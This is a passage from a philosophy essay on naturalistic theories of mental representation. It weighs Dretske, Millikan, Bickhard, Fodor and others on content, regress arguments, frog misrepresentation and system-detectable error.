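Bickhard is therefore right about present behaviour, and the last of these results is enough for his claim that nothing in an organism now depends on its past *as past*. But he seems to be wrong about how the wiring came about, where Dretske's "because" can be causal.

The result about the two feeders is harder to interpret, because the contents of Lena's and Rita's states differ precisely in which feeder the lamp goes with. Dretske could say, as with the barns, that different causes may have the same effect. Or he could say that both rats' states have the same content, that a press will bring a pellet. The second answer has the advantage of explaining Lena's success in the new cage, since she gets a pellet there just as her state represents. If her state instead represents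 the left feeder, it is false in the new cage, and its falsity does not help explain why her press succeeds.

The drawback is that learned signals would then tend to be about reward and little else. A rat that has learned where the water is and another that has learned which of its neighbours bites would both have states whose content is roughly "this movement will bring reward". Dretske wanted to explain how a state can be about a definite condition in the world. More specific content would be closer to an ordinary belief, but it would also include more that made no difference to learning.

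Timing is also a problem, because on Dretske's theory C represents F only after it has acquired the function of indicating F, and it acquires this function by gaining control of M. So the correlation between C and F helped to form the connection between C and M, but C's content didn't, because C represented nothing until the connection had formed. Similarly, a soldier's wound makes his leg drag and also makes his limp a war injury, but the limp's being a war injury doesn't make the leg drag.

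Dretske can accept much of this. In a passage that O'Brien quotes, he sets out to show how "the relationship underlying C's semantic character" can explain why C causes M. He asks only that the facts that give C its content also explain why C controls the movement. In Lena's case, the correlation does both. Whether this counts as content doing causal work depends partly on what one hoped for. The correlation explains more than the Hoboken brick's origin does, since coming from Hoboken did nothing to give the brick its weight. But its role falls short of the everyday idea that a belief makes a difference, at the moment of action, by being about one thing and not another.

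### Three theses that cannot all be true

O'Brien explains why the everyday idea is so hard to preserve. Most philosophers of mind find each of these three theses plausible:

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their contents.
2. The intrinsic properties of the brain do not determine those contents.
3. The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

The first thesis is common sense, and much of cognitive science depends on it. People open an umbrella because they think it is raining. The second follows from any theory on which content depends on present or past causal relations to the surroundings. Neuroscience supports the third, since the state of the nervous system seems to determine which muscles contract, however that state arose. But the theses conflict if mental states are brain states, because the brain's intrinsic properties cause behavior, and content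 is neither one of those properties nor determined by them.

Strictly, the conflict also requires that a brain state cause behaviour *only* in virtue of its intrinsic properties. O'Brien plainly intends this, because he says those properties wholly determine the muscular changes. Dretske avoids the contradiction by separating two questions that are easily confused because the word "cause" covers both. He can accept that intrinsic properties alone determine which muscles contract when C occurs, and add that C's past relations to F explain why C has those intrinsic properties and its connections. In his sense of "behaviour", the past relations are then also part of the explanation of behaviour.

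Other philosophers give up one of the theses. O'Brien suggests that Daniel Dennett's view, on which ascribing beliefs is a useful way of predicting what a system will do, can be read as rejecting the first. Tyler Burge and others argue that relations to the environment help to cause behaviour. They describe behaviour in terms of more than bodily movements, so reaching for water and reaching for a different liquid that looks the same count as different behaviours, even if the arm moves in the same way. Many critics reply that neuroscience does not classify behaviour like this.

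The most popular response has been to revise the second thesis and look for "narrow" content, which the brain's intrinsic properties do determine. Jerry Fodor, for instance, proposed that narrow content is a rule that yields a truth condition once a context is given. Critics usually object that this isn't really content, because someone who thinks about an apple is thinking about a fruit, not about a rule or a role in the brain. Bickhard also disagrees with the teleosemantic version of the second thesis, since he holds that a system's present organisation fixes its content. But for him that organisation includes the ways the system can interact with its surroundings as well as the brain's intrinsic properties.

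O'Brien thinks that Dretske misidentified the useful relation in the thermostat. A manufacturer wants a strip whose curvature varies systematically with the temperature. If the strip warmed and cooled without changing shape, the temperature would still affect it, but the strip would be useless. If something other than the temperature kept the curvature matched to the temperature, the thermostat would still work. O'Brien concludes that this orderly correspondence, not the causal link from temperature to strip, explains how the device can control the furnace. He takes this as a clue to his own solution, in which content depends on resemblance.

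This objection is less damaging to Dretske than it looks. O'Brien acknowledges in a footnote that Dretske officially counts any correlation that is not a coincidence as indication, whether or not one thing causes the other. Lena's training would then have gone just as well if the feeder had no influence on the lamp, as long as an experimenter's timetable made them go together on 90 of 100 trials.

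More seriously, Dretske's explanation fits Lena much better than it fits a person acting on a new thought. Suppose a driver hears on the radio that the bridge ahead is closed and takes another road. If the driver has never had that thought before, past rewards can't have connected it with turning the wheel. Learning may have shaped the thought's parts and the driver's habits of reasoning. But it would take a much fuller theory to show that the content of the thought itself had a structuring role, and people are surest that content matters in cases like this.

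### Explanations in neuroscience that leave history out

If a state gets its content from its learning history, scientists who explain behaviour in terms of content should care about that history. Hacohen (2022), in *The Problem with Appealing to History in Defining Neural Representations*, argues that neuroscientists often do not. Computational explanations account for a capacity by describing the steps through which the brain gets from an input to an output, and Hacohen claims that many of them are entirely independent of history. If having a history is part of what makes a neural state a representation, then the fact that it is a representation adds nothing to these explanations. A theory meant to secure a place for representations in neuroscience would therefore remove their explanatory role.

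A neuroscientist who recorded from the two rats, Lena and Rita, would trace the same route in both, from the eye to C and from C to the muscles of the forepaw. Nothing along that route would give the neuroscientist a reason to distinguish a state about the left feeder from a state about the right one, and only the training records would reveal the difference.

Hacohen also adapts the Swampman case to states of this kind, which are parts of brain processes and not a person's own beliefs. The standard reply to Swampman is that representation is a scientific kind, so our intuitions about its nature may be wrong. Richmond notes in *What Really Lives in the Swamp* that many philosophers consider this reply conclusive. It has less force here because Hacohen appeals to what neuroscientists explain rather than to intuition, and if representation is a scientific kind, scientific practice is the right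 place to look for its nature.

Shea, who does ground many functions in history, argues that content helps explain behaviour. He grants that one can identify the causes of behaviour in purely neural terms. But he argues that to understand why this pattern of neural activity produces this kind of behaviour, one has to know what in the environment the activity is about.

As with the lion's successful leaps, the argument supports a role for relations to the environment more clearly than a role for the past. Lena's training explains why she presses, but it explains her present success only insofar as her surroundings have stayed the same. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* also defends the explanatory role of content, in reply to Frances Egan, who argues that content must be both essential and naturalistic to explain anything. The paper presents a neuroscientific case as meeting both conditions.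 But accepting that content explains something doesn't require accepting that a learning history fixes it.

For both Dretske and Millikan, history does provide a standard for failure, and Hacohen needs another source for one. In a companion paper, *What Are Neural Representations?* (2022), he proposes to replace historical functions with Cummins functions, which are contributions to a system's capacities. The relevant capacity depends on what the scientist is trying to explain. Someone studying how Lena gets food might take C to represent that a pellet is available, while someone studying her eyesight might take it to represent that the lamp is on. This keeps content useful to the neuroscientist without appealing to the past, but it would not satisfy Bickhard, who wants the content of Lena's state to depend on Lena.

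## Morse code and the neutrino counter: the regress of interpreters

A scientist who decides what a rat's brain state represents must already be able to represent rats, pellets and lamps. Bickhard sees this as a problem for any theory on which a system gets its content from someone else, and he illustrates it with Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter "s" only because telegraph operators know the dots, the letter and the link between them. Bickhard calls such a representation an encoding, because it stands in for another representation and gets its content from it. Encodings are useful, since a telegraph can send dots but not letters. But they don't let anyone represent something new, because someone who had no representation of "s" could not get one from three dots.

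Bickhard also gives an example of borrowed content that, unlike Morse code, involves no convention. Fusion in the sun produces neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and physicists count them with detectors deep in mines. Because the count varies with the fusion, Bickhard (2007), in *Language as an interaction system*, accepts that it carries information about the sun, in the sense in which any two things that vary together carry information about each other. But he argues that the count represents fusion only for someone who already knows about neutrino counts, fusion and the connection between them. A miner who knew no physics would learn nothing about the sun from the number on the display.

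The neutrino example shows that a natural correlation is not enough for representation, but not that somebody's knowledge is what's missing. Bickhard writes that a correlation can serve as an encoding only if someone knows about it and can make use of it. A physicist does both, so we can't tell from the example which of the two matters. Perhaps a state could represent something because a system uses it in a way that works only under certain conditions, even if the system knows nothing about the correlation. Much of the dispute over the regress is about whether this is possible.

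### Why codes cannot go all the way down

Bickhard calls the assumption that all representation is encoding "encodingism". In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, he argues that this assumption contradicts itself. The version of the argument below includes the point about external relations from his later work.

1. Three dots could have stood for another letter, or for nothing. They are externally related to their content, so something else has to supply it.
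2. The operator's representation of "s" supplies it.
3. If all representation is encoding, the operator's representation is an encoding too, and a further representation has to supply *its* content.
4. This series either goes on for ever or stops somewhere.
5. If it goes on for ever, every member depends on the next for its content and none has any of its own.
6. If it stops at some representation X, there is nothing from which X can borrow. We can say only that X stands for whatever X stands for, which gives it no content at all.
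7. Some representations are therefore not encodings.

This is hard to dispute given what Bickhard means by an encoding, but few of his opponents would want to dispute it. Someone who holds that a brain state represents snakes because snakes cause it, or because such states helped the animal's ancestors, is not saying that the state gets its content from another representation.

Bickhard therefore has to show that these theories are really forms of encodingism. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, he compares a natural correspondence to a symbol on a map. The symbol represents a church for us because we know what it stands for, and he thinks a natural correspondence likewise becomes a representation only when someone discovers it and knows what it is a correspondence with. This is the same inference as in the neutrino counter example, and it has the same gap.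 It assumes that knowledge is what turns a correspondence into a representation, which a defender of Millikan or Dretske denies.

A related argument concerns how representation began. Nothing represented anything thirteen billion years ago, and many things do now, so representations must have arisen from things that were not representations. Encodings can't explain this, because they borrow their content from representations that already exist. Jerry Fodor argued that learning only combines representations the learner already has and tests the results, so the basic representations must be innate. Bickhard replies that this merely moves the problem to evolution. If evolution could produce representations from scratch, Fodor has given no reason why a brain could not. Fodor himself was inclined to think that "the argument has to be wrong".

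Bickhard claims that no theory based on external relations can explain how representation began. That seems too strong. Millikan starts from copying and selection, and Dretske from correlation and reward. None of these is itself a representation, so both theories at least have the right kind of starting point.

### The table, the tree and the supernova

Bickhard argues that correspondence gives no reason to say that the brain activity caused by looking at a table represents the table rather than something else it corresponds to. The activity also corresponds to activity in the retina, to the light in front of the eyes and to quantum events in the table's surface. It corresponds to the table as it was when the light left it, about ten billionths of a second earlier if the table is three metres away, and to the table yesterday. If the table is wooden, the activity also corresponds to the tree,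 the sunlight in which the tree grew and the events in the sun that produced the sunlight. It corresponds, too, to the ancient supernova from which the table's materials generally came. All of these are causally related to the brain activity, as the table is.

The same surplus appears in neuroscience. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, discusses Schultz and Gava's definition of neural codes as the rules that relate sensory events in the world to the activity of neurons. Heart cells also fire, at a rate that varies with how fast a person runs, yet Schultz and Gava do not accept that these cells encode running speed. Brette objects that their definition does not explain why not.

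Some further condition has to pick out one correspondence from the rest. Millikan looks for the condition that explains why the consumer's responses succeeded in the past. People who walked round tables avoided bruises because there were tables in their path, and the supernova does not explain this in the same way. Such a condition narrows the candidates, but whether it always leaves exactly one is a harder question.

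Bickhard dismisses attempts to solve the problem because, he says, they all take the perspective of someone observing both the organism and its environment. This reason is weak as it stands, since anyone who describes how an animal deals with its surroundings takes that perspective, including Bickhard in his own examples. The facts could be true without an observer, even if stating them requires one.

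Bickhard also uses an argument from the psychologist Jean Piaget against the idea that representations are copies of the world. We would have to know the original already to make a copy of it, so copying can't be how we come to know it. Bickhard extends the point to encodings, arguing that a system would need to know what its world was like before it could set up encodings of it.

Piaget's argument shows that knowledge can't come from deliberate copying, as when a painter keeps looking from the sitter to the canvas. But a match can arise in other ways. A foot leaves a matching print in wet sand without anyone's knowing its shape, and learning can fit an animal to its surroundings without prior knowledge, as it did with Lena, the trained rat. The footprint doesn't represent the foot to the sand, though, so a likeness is not enough for representation.

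### Does the brain need a reader?

In the best-known form of the regress, a code in the brain seems to need a reader that is also in the brain. Philosophers call this imagined reader a homunculus, or little man. The homunculus needs its own representations to understand what it reads, and if these are codes too, it needs another reader inside it.

Brette started a debate about such readers in neuroscience with *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). Neuroscientists say that a neuron encodes a feature of a stimulus when its firing varies with that feature in an experiment. This describes only a correlation. Brette objects when they also say that the brain "decodes" the firing, because only the experimenter knows both the firing and the stimulus. For example, many sensory neurons fire less and less while a stimulus stays the same. Some researchers argue that this adaptation lets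 the neurons transmit more information. Brette replies that it does so only for someone who knows how the code has changed, and the rest of the brain cannot find this out because it has no separate access to the stimulus.

In *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, a commentary on Brette's article, Mirski and Bickhard (2019) argue that the mistake harms any model of cognition, not only models in neuroscience. In a passage that Brette quotes, they apply the lesson of Morse code to the brain. An interpreter has to represent both ends of a code and the relation between them, but a theory of the mind is meant to explain this ability. Barack and Jaegle (2019) defend coding as coherent and useful for modelling the brain. Their defence concerns the causal claims in such models, and one could accept it while denying that anything in the brain understands a code.

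In 1961 the psychologist Fred Attneave argued that homunculi, or inner interpreters, lead to a regress only if we make one of them do everything. Daniel Dennett later developed the idea that an intelligent system could consist of homunculi less intelligent than the whole, each made of still simpler ones, until the parts are simple enough for mindless machinery to do their jobs. A machine for receiving Morse code could work this way. One part measures how long each tone lasts, another counts the short tones, and a third detects a pause and prints "s" if the count is three. The machine decodes the message even though no part of it knows Morse code.

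Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, argues that this strategy fails because an outer controller depends on the one inside it for instructions, so all the controllers must have the same responsibilities and none can be simpler than the last. This is true of the original regress, but the parts of the Morse machine do different jobs side by side, and none contains a smaller version of the whole. Nizami also objects that Attneave and Dennett try to reduce states that are about something to states that are not. But anyone who thinks representation has a natural origin must explain how states that are about something can come from states that are not, and Bickhard accepts this task.

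The Morse machine shows a limit of Dennett's reply. It turns dots into a letter, but the letter still means something only to people who can read. Dividing the work into simple steps explains how a system can get from one code to another without an inner reader, but not why either code has content.

A better place to look for content is where a signal leads to action. Brette describes a reflex in which a sensory neuron fires when a muscle stretches and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Brette argues that we can understand this circuit without looking for a code in the sensory neuron. A follower of Millikan can agree that the motor neuron does not interpret the signal, and still call it a consumer of the signal. On this view, the signal represents stretch if contracting helped the animal's ancestors because the muscle had stretched. The account does not start a regress,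 because the motor neuron needs no representation of stretch to respond, though it may seem generous to find representation in so simple a reflex.

*Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* supports the distinction between receiving a signal and interpreting it. Text sealed forever inside an opaque block cannot function as a representation, and a representation in the brain must likewise be available to something that produces a response. But this doesn't mean that whatever receives the signal has to solve the whole problem of perception again.

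Bickhard needs this distinction as much as Millikan does. In a footnote to the 2007 article, he allows that a system can have functional access to its own internal states without representing them. Otherwise the anticipations in his theory would need interpreters too. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* raises this objection against theories on which the nervous system predicts the sensory effects of movements. It argues that something would have to interpret the prediction and decide what to do with it, which leads to an endless series of homunculi. No homunculus is needed if a circuit can subtract the predicted signal from the actual one and use the difference to correct the movement. But if Bickhard's anticipations can work without an interpreter, so can the signals in Millikan's theory.

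Bickhard would say that his anticipations have an advantage, because their content is internally related to them. Lundh (2025), in *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, quotes Bickhard's claim, from his recent book, that only content "carried internally, intrinsically" can halt the regress. Bickhard argues that an indication that an interaction is appropriate necessarily presupposes the conditions under which the interaction would succeed, so no homunculus has to add them afterwards.

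This would stop the regress, but it is not the only way to do so. The regress starts only if someone has to supply the content. On Millikan's account, content comes from a history of selection, which nobody has to supply. Bickhard can still object that this history has no effect on what the animal does now, or that the animal has no access to it, but neither objection involves a regress. The inner regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the brain literally reads its own codes, but it does not refute Millikan.

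### The observer outside the animal

Bickhard argues that Dretske's theory requires an interpreter outside the head. As Bickhard reads Dretske, content depends on the best explanation of the animal's behaviour, so there must be an explainer who represents both the animal and its surroundings. If the explainer's representations also depend on someone's explanation, another explainer is needed, and so on. Such theories, in the words of the 2007 article, have "moved the homunculus outside the organism".

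The replies about inner readers do not help here. The scientist is not part of the rat, so dividing the rat's brain into simpler parts does not remove the scientist. The rat's motor system can use a signal without interpreting it, but that does not help either if the signal gets its content from what the scientist says about it.

Dretske's best defence is that "explanation" can mean either an account that a person gives or the facts because of which something happened. A drop in the sun's fusion would explain a drop in the number of neutrinos passing through the mine even if there were no physicists. Dretske needs only the second sense, since the correlation in Lena's training shaped her brain whether or not anyone discovered it.

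The outer regress does threaten theories on which content depends on somebody's interests. One example is Hacohen's proposal, which ties the content of a neural state to what a scientist is trying to explain. If the scientist's own thoughts got their content this way, someone would have to be studying the scientist, someone else would have to be studying that person, and so on. Hacohen can avoid this by applying the proposal only to the neural states that neuroscientists investigate, but would then need a different theory to explain how the scientists themselves can think about anything. Dennett's view of belief faces the same choice if it means that having a belief consists in someone's finding it useful to ascribe one.

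The defence of Dretske leaves part of Bickhard's complaint unanswered. In *Not just a bad metaphor, but a little piece of a big bad metaphor* (2019), another commentary on Brette, Reeke asks how a neuron's firing comes to signify something to the neurons that receive it, and not just to the experimenter who records it. A learning history can determine what the firing signifies without any observer. But as the case of Lena and Rita showed, that history could have been different without changing anything for the receiving neurons.

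## The frog and the dot: error for an observer and error for the animal

When a small dark dot moves across a screen in front of a frog, cells in the frog's visual system fire and the frog flicks out its tongue, but it gets nothing to eat. On most teleosemantic theories, the frog has misrepresented the dot. Bickhard asks whether this is an error for the frog, or only for someone who watches the frog and knows what its ancestors ate.

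### Fly, food or small dark thing

Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what its state represents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute about that. Millikan works out the content from the consumer of the state, which here is the machinery that controls the tongue. That machinery fed the frog's ancestors when there was food where the tongue landed, so on her account the state represents that there is frog food at that place.

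Karen Neander starts instead from the visual system that produces the state. Selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, not to their nutritional value, so she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga favour "fly", because belonging to one natural kind explains why the other properties so often occur together.

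These proposals classify the same events differently. In the table, the dot counts as a moving thing, and the last column covers a hypothetical case in which a fault in the frog's brain triggers the state while a pale grub lies still in front of the frog.

| Proposed content | Dot on a screen | Small, dark, edible beetle crawling past | Pale, motionless, edible grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | false | true | true |
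| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | true | true | false |
| Small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | false | true | false |
| Fly (Martínez, Artiga) | false | false | false |

On Neander's view, frogs seldom misrepresent, but they can. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

Fodor doubts that selection can determine what the frog's detector represents. Suppose that flies were the only small, dark, moving things in some pond. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the detector's function either way. But if the content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog. Even without this supposition, selection favoured the detector for a chain of effects. It responded to small dark things, which helped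 the frog catch them, which fed the frog, which helped it survive. Millikan and Neander each have a principled reason for choosing one link in the chain, but they choose different links.

Millikan's choice may also make the content too specific. Flies that were infected or had a crow beside them didn't benefit the frog's ancestors, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such conditions. This seems right, but it makes the content depend partly on what the eyes can pick up, which was Neander's starting point. Neander's content suits the study of how frogs pick out a target, but it leaves out what makes the target worth catching.

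Daniel Dennett, Papineau in his earlier work and Karl Bergman accept that the frog's state has no single determinate content. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and thinks it explains why theorists keep disagreeing. Indeterminacy is a reasonable conclusion about a frog that treats flies, beetles and dots alike, but it means there may be no definite answer to whether the frog has misrepresented the dot.

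### Being wrong and being able to find out

Suppose Millikan is right and the frog's state is false of the dot. Being in error, being describable as in error and being able to discover the error are three different things. A man who dies believing a buried box holds gold, when it holds lead, is in error even if nobody ever opens the box. A sundial in bright moonlight shows the wrong hour, but we can describe it as wrong only because people use sundials to tell the time. A walker who mistakes a rope for a snake can discover the error by coming closer.

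Bickhard in effect treats the frog of teleosemantics like the sundial. In *Interaction and Representation*, he asks whether a frog could know anything about the evolutionary history of its fly representations, or compare that history with a pebble it has just snapped at. An observer who knows about both can call the snap an error. Since the frog cannot make the comparison, Bickhard infers that its state is neither right nor wrong *for the frog*, and so represents nothing for the frog.

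An error "for the frog" can mean one that is bad for the frog or one that the frog can discover. Snapping at dots is bad for a frog because it wastes energy, whether or not anyone is watching, just as a lack of vitamin C is bad for a sailor who has never heard of vitamins. An error could therefore belong to the frog, unlike the sundial's, even if the frog could not discover it. Bickhard needs a further argument to show that representation also requires the possibility of discovery.

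### The argument from learning, and the sceptic

An error is *system-detectable* if the system that makes it can sometimes discover it, however unreliably. Bickhard requires this because, he argues, error could not otherwise guide behaviour, and learning would be impossible. If snapping at a dot and snapping at a fly had exactly the same consequences inside the frog, nothing the frog did later could depend on which had happened. Its behaviour might still change with age, but only in built-in ways, as when a tadpole loses its tail.

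Because content has to be compared with the world, Bickhard takes up an old sceptical argument. To find out whether your representation of a room is correct, you would have to compare it with the room. But looking again only gives you another representation, and you cannot see the room without representing it. The sceptic concludes that nobody can ever discover whether their representations are true or false.

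Philosophers often set this argument aside as insoluble. Bickhard thinks they shouldn't, because if nobody can detect error then nobody can learn from it. Animals do learn from their errors, so the sceptic must be wrong. In Bickhard's own theory, the system compares how it anticipated an interaction would go with how it actually goes, and both are available inside the system. He argues that his rivals have no such alternative and so cannot answer the sceptic.

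Bickhard says that explaining system-detectable error is equivalent to overcoming the sceptical argument, which seems too strong. The sceptic asks what could justify trusting a check that might itself be mistaken, but a learner only needs checks that are right often enough to improve what it does. Since Bickhard allows error detection to be fallible and occasional, a theory could explain it without refuting the sceptic.

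### What the frog would need to reach

Bickhard argues that Millikan's frog has no access to its history-based content. Even with access, he argues, it could not compare that content with the dot without representing what is really on the screen, which is the ability a theory of representation is supposed to explain.

The charge about access confuses what a state represents with what makes it represent that. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state represents food, not the history of frogs. To discover that the state is false, the frog has to register that there is no food there, which it can do by sensing that its mouth is empty. Similarly, someone who mistakes a glass of water for gin can discover the error by tasting it, without any theory of what makes a thought be about gin.

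The empty mouth also suggests how the frog could make a comparison without stepping outside its representations. Its eyes and mouth give it conflicting information about the same event. This check is fallible, because the frog's mouth will also be empty if its tongue misses a real fly, but Bickhard requires only a fallible check.

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski develop a reply along these lines in their 2020 chapter *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, which defends a form of teleosemantics in which systems detect errors by checking whether their representations cohere. They argue that if a system has or works with such a mechanism, the truth or falsity of a representation makes a causal difference. In a later paper, *Representationalism and Rationality*, they still hold that a state's content does not depend on the agent's structure alone. They therefore accept much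 of what Bickhard demands but deny that content must be internal to meet it.

Coherence has limits as a test. When the frog's eyes and mouth conflict, the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. If a pellet tasted like a fly, the frog's eyes and mouth would agree and both be wrong. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book about misrepresentation, considers whether coherence is a guide to truth and argues that apparent counterexamples do not undermine its role in "epistemic hygiene". Bickhard's anticipations have a similar limitation. When an interaction fails, the system can tell that a condition it relied on did not hold, but not which one.

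Bickhard could press his objection by asking what makes the state of the mouth represent the absence of food. If the answer is again selection history, the frog is comparing two contents without access to either. It has only two physical states that affect what it does next. This is a fair description of the frog, but it is a problem for Millikan only if those states are not enough to detect an error.

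### The cow on a dark night

Fodor's theory of content does not depend on history. He holds, roughly, that a state represents what it carries information about, so he faces the same problem that the cat and the small fox raised for the crude causal theory. If cows set off a state, COW, and a horse also sets it off on a dark night, COW seems to be true of the horse too.

Fodor's solution is asymmetric dependence, the condition that the link between horses and COW depends on the link between cows and COW, but not the reverse. A horse on a dark night sets off COW only because it is mistaken for a cow, so horses would not set off COW if cows did not. Cows would still set it off even if horses never did. COW therefore represents cows, and a person who applies it to a horse is in error.

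Bickhard gives a counterexample from cell biology. A neurotransmitter, a molecule that carries signals between nerve cells, docks on a receptor in a cell's surface and sets off activity inside the cell. A poison that mimics the neurotransmitter can dock on the same receptor and set off the same activity, but only because the neurotransmitter can. The neurotransmitter would still dock if the poison could not, so the dependence is asymmetric, as it is with cows and horses. Yet the cell has not mistaken the poison for anything; at most, it has malfunctioned.

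The example shows that asymmetric dependence is not sufficient for representation. Bickhard describes asymmetric dependence as a partial criterion, so Fodor could look for a further condition that thoughts satisfy and receptors do not. The example also assumes that the cell represents nothing. A follower of Millikan who accepts that a stretch reflex involves representation might say the same about the neurotransmitter, and so count the poison as a false signal.

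Bickhard also objects that an animal could never detect its errors, because it could not work out what would set off its states if cows or horses did not. But this again requires the animal to know what fixes its content. A traveller who walks up to the supposed cow and finds a horse has discovered the error without thinking about asymmetric dependence.

Fodor knew that this ability mattered. In a passage that Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, he compares himself with Macbeth, who is startled by a dagger that isn't there. Both make mistakes, he writes, but "we are both in a position to recover", whereas frogs have no way at all of telling flies from pellets. Fodor did not take the idea much further, as Bielecka and Miłkowski note, but Bickhard turned it into a test for every theory of representation.

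### Correcting a mistake without comparing contents

Bickhard says that simple control devices are guided by error, and that such guidance requires detectable errors of representation. Bielecka and Miłkowski give a reason to doubt this. James Watt's governor for steam engines repeatedly corrects errors of speed without detecting any error of representation. Its two weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and gradually close the steam valve. But if the belt that drives the arms slips, they turn too slowly and leave the valve too far open, and nothing in the governor can register that they no longer match the engine's speed.

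Bielecka and Miłkowski think a system detects misrepresentation only if some part of it responds to how accurate its states are. A more advanced engine controller could do this by comparing two independent indicators of the engine's speed.

An animal can learn from failure without comparing the content of its state with the world. When Lena, the trained rat, pressed the lever and got no pellet, the connection between the lamp and the press weakened. No part of her brain had to check the content "the left feeder is full" against the feeder. A frog could learn to ignore dots in the same way, if the link between its visual state and its tongue weakened each time it caught nothing. So learning from failure does not show that an animal has access to the contents of its states.

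Bickhard might say that even this involves a representation, because pressing involves anticipating a pellet, and the anticipation turns out to be false. In *Interaction and Representation*, he explains that whether a system enters the internal state it anticipated can influence what it does next, without the system having to represent whether it did. This explains well how error can have effects without starting a regress, but it makes it harder for him to object when Millikan appeals to equally simple processes in the frog.

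Bickhard and Millikan still differ over what a failed interaction shows. For Bickhard, it contradicts the content itself, which was that the interaction could go in a certain way, whereas for Millikan an empty mouth is only evidence that there was no food. If the tongue misses a real fly, the frog was wrong on Bickhard's theory but right on Millikan's. Bickhard connects error more closely to its detection by making the content about the interaction. On Neander's theory the connection is looser still, because the dot really was small, dark and moving. A frog that learned to ignore it would be changing how it responds to a true representation.

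### Does a frog that never learns represent nothing?

Bickhard states his criterion in two ways. *The Interactivist Model* requires a theory of representation to account for the possibility that systems detect their own errors. *Interaction and Representation* requires that a representation itself be capable of error that the system can detect. The argument from learning supports only the first version, since it shows that some systems sometimes detect some errors, not that every state must be open to correction. Someone may have a false belief about what Julius Caesar ate on a certain morning, even though no check could now expose it.

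Applying the test to kinds of state would avoid this problem, because people can correct many of their beliefs about the past. But it would still exclude the frog's visual state if frogs can never tell a fly from a dot, and we would need a way to decide which states are of the same kind. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, applies the test to a whole mechanism. He adopts Bickhard's error detection as one of four conditions that together suffice to make a mechanism representational, but does not claim that each is necessary. A mechanism could detect error by monitoring whether actions fail, or by predicting the feedback from a successful action and comparing it with the actual feedback. On this view, a frog that could do neither would be a less clear case of an animal that represents, but could still be one.

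Others have set stricter standards. Bielecka and Miłkowski report Davidson's view that a creature must recognise an error to truly make one. In 1986, Dretske required a capacity to learn, although his reason concerned determinate content. His example was a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it down to mud that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet can draw it upwards to its death, but this involves no error if the internal magnets indicate only magnetic north. Dretske argued that an animal represents the more distant condition (here, low oxygen) only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this seems to rule out representation by innate senses, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

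Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, uses error detection to determine what a state represents. On this theory, a state represents whatever it reliably tends to track better as the animal learns from its failed predictions. Buckner imagines a bird whose state correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. If the bird gradually stops pecking at pebbles and dots but continues to eat beetles, learning is making the state track prey better, so the bird's early pecks at dots were errors. The process that exposes errors therefore also helps to settle whether the state represents "fly", "food" or "small dark thing".

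Buckner's theory relies on learning, so it can't assign content to a frog that never changes, but that doesn't mean the frog represents nothing. Buckner suggests that there may be several levels of content, with natural selection providing the most basic and the correction of predictions providing a richer one. For inflexible learners such as frogs, he favours modest contents, close to Neander's. One difficulty for his theory is that where a young bird's learning will lead depends on its surroundings as well as its brain, so two birds with the same brain could have states with different contents, as Lena and Rita did. Bickhard could object that the bird has no more access to a future correlation than to a past one.

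In *Interactivism*, Bickhard avoids having to choose whether the frog represents a fly, food or a small dark thing. On his account, the visual state has no content and only distinguishes one type of situation from others. It leads the frog to set up an indication that it can flick its tongue and eat, and this indication can be true or false. The frog will survive only if such situations usually contain flies, but it does not have to represent this. When it snaps at the dot and gets nothing, the indication is false, and the frog itself can detect this from the failed interaction.

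On this account the frog can represent even if it never learns, because registering a failure is different from learning from it. The failure must at least be able to affect what happens next in the frog, perhaps by making it snap again instead of swallowing. If an empty mouth made no difference to anything the frog did, it would be hard to see in what sense the frog had registered the failure. But an empty mouth and a full one are both physical outcomes, and Bickhard still has to explain what makes the empty one a failure.

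## The bacterium in the sugar gradient: norms and content from present organisation

An empty mouth is bad for a frog because the frog needs food to stay alive. Bickhard bases his account of norms on this kind of dependence and starts with things much simpler than frogs.

Some things last because nothing strong enough disturbs them. An atom keeps its structure until something hits it with enough energy to break it up, and it would last just as well in isolation. Other things last only while energy or matter flows through them. Physicists call these processes "far from thermodynamic equilibrium", where equilibrium is the settled state they reach if cut off from their surroundings. Pumps can keep a vat of chemicals far from equilibrium, but the chemicals settle towards it when the pumps stop.

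A candle flame helps to keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns into vapour that burns. The hot air rises, carrying off waste gases and drawing in fresh oxygen, and the flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. A process that helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence is a self-maintaining system.

A bacterium can change what it does when conditions change, whereas the flame can only burn and has no alternative when the wax runs out. In an example Bickhard takes from Donald Campbell, a bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it increases. If it is heading towards less sugar, it stops and tumbles before swimming off again. Swimming helps to keep it alive in the first situation but not in the second, so the bacterium maintains itself by switching activities. Bickhard calls such a system *recursively* self-maintaining,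 because it maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

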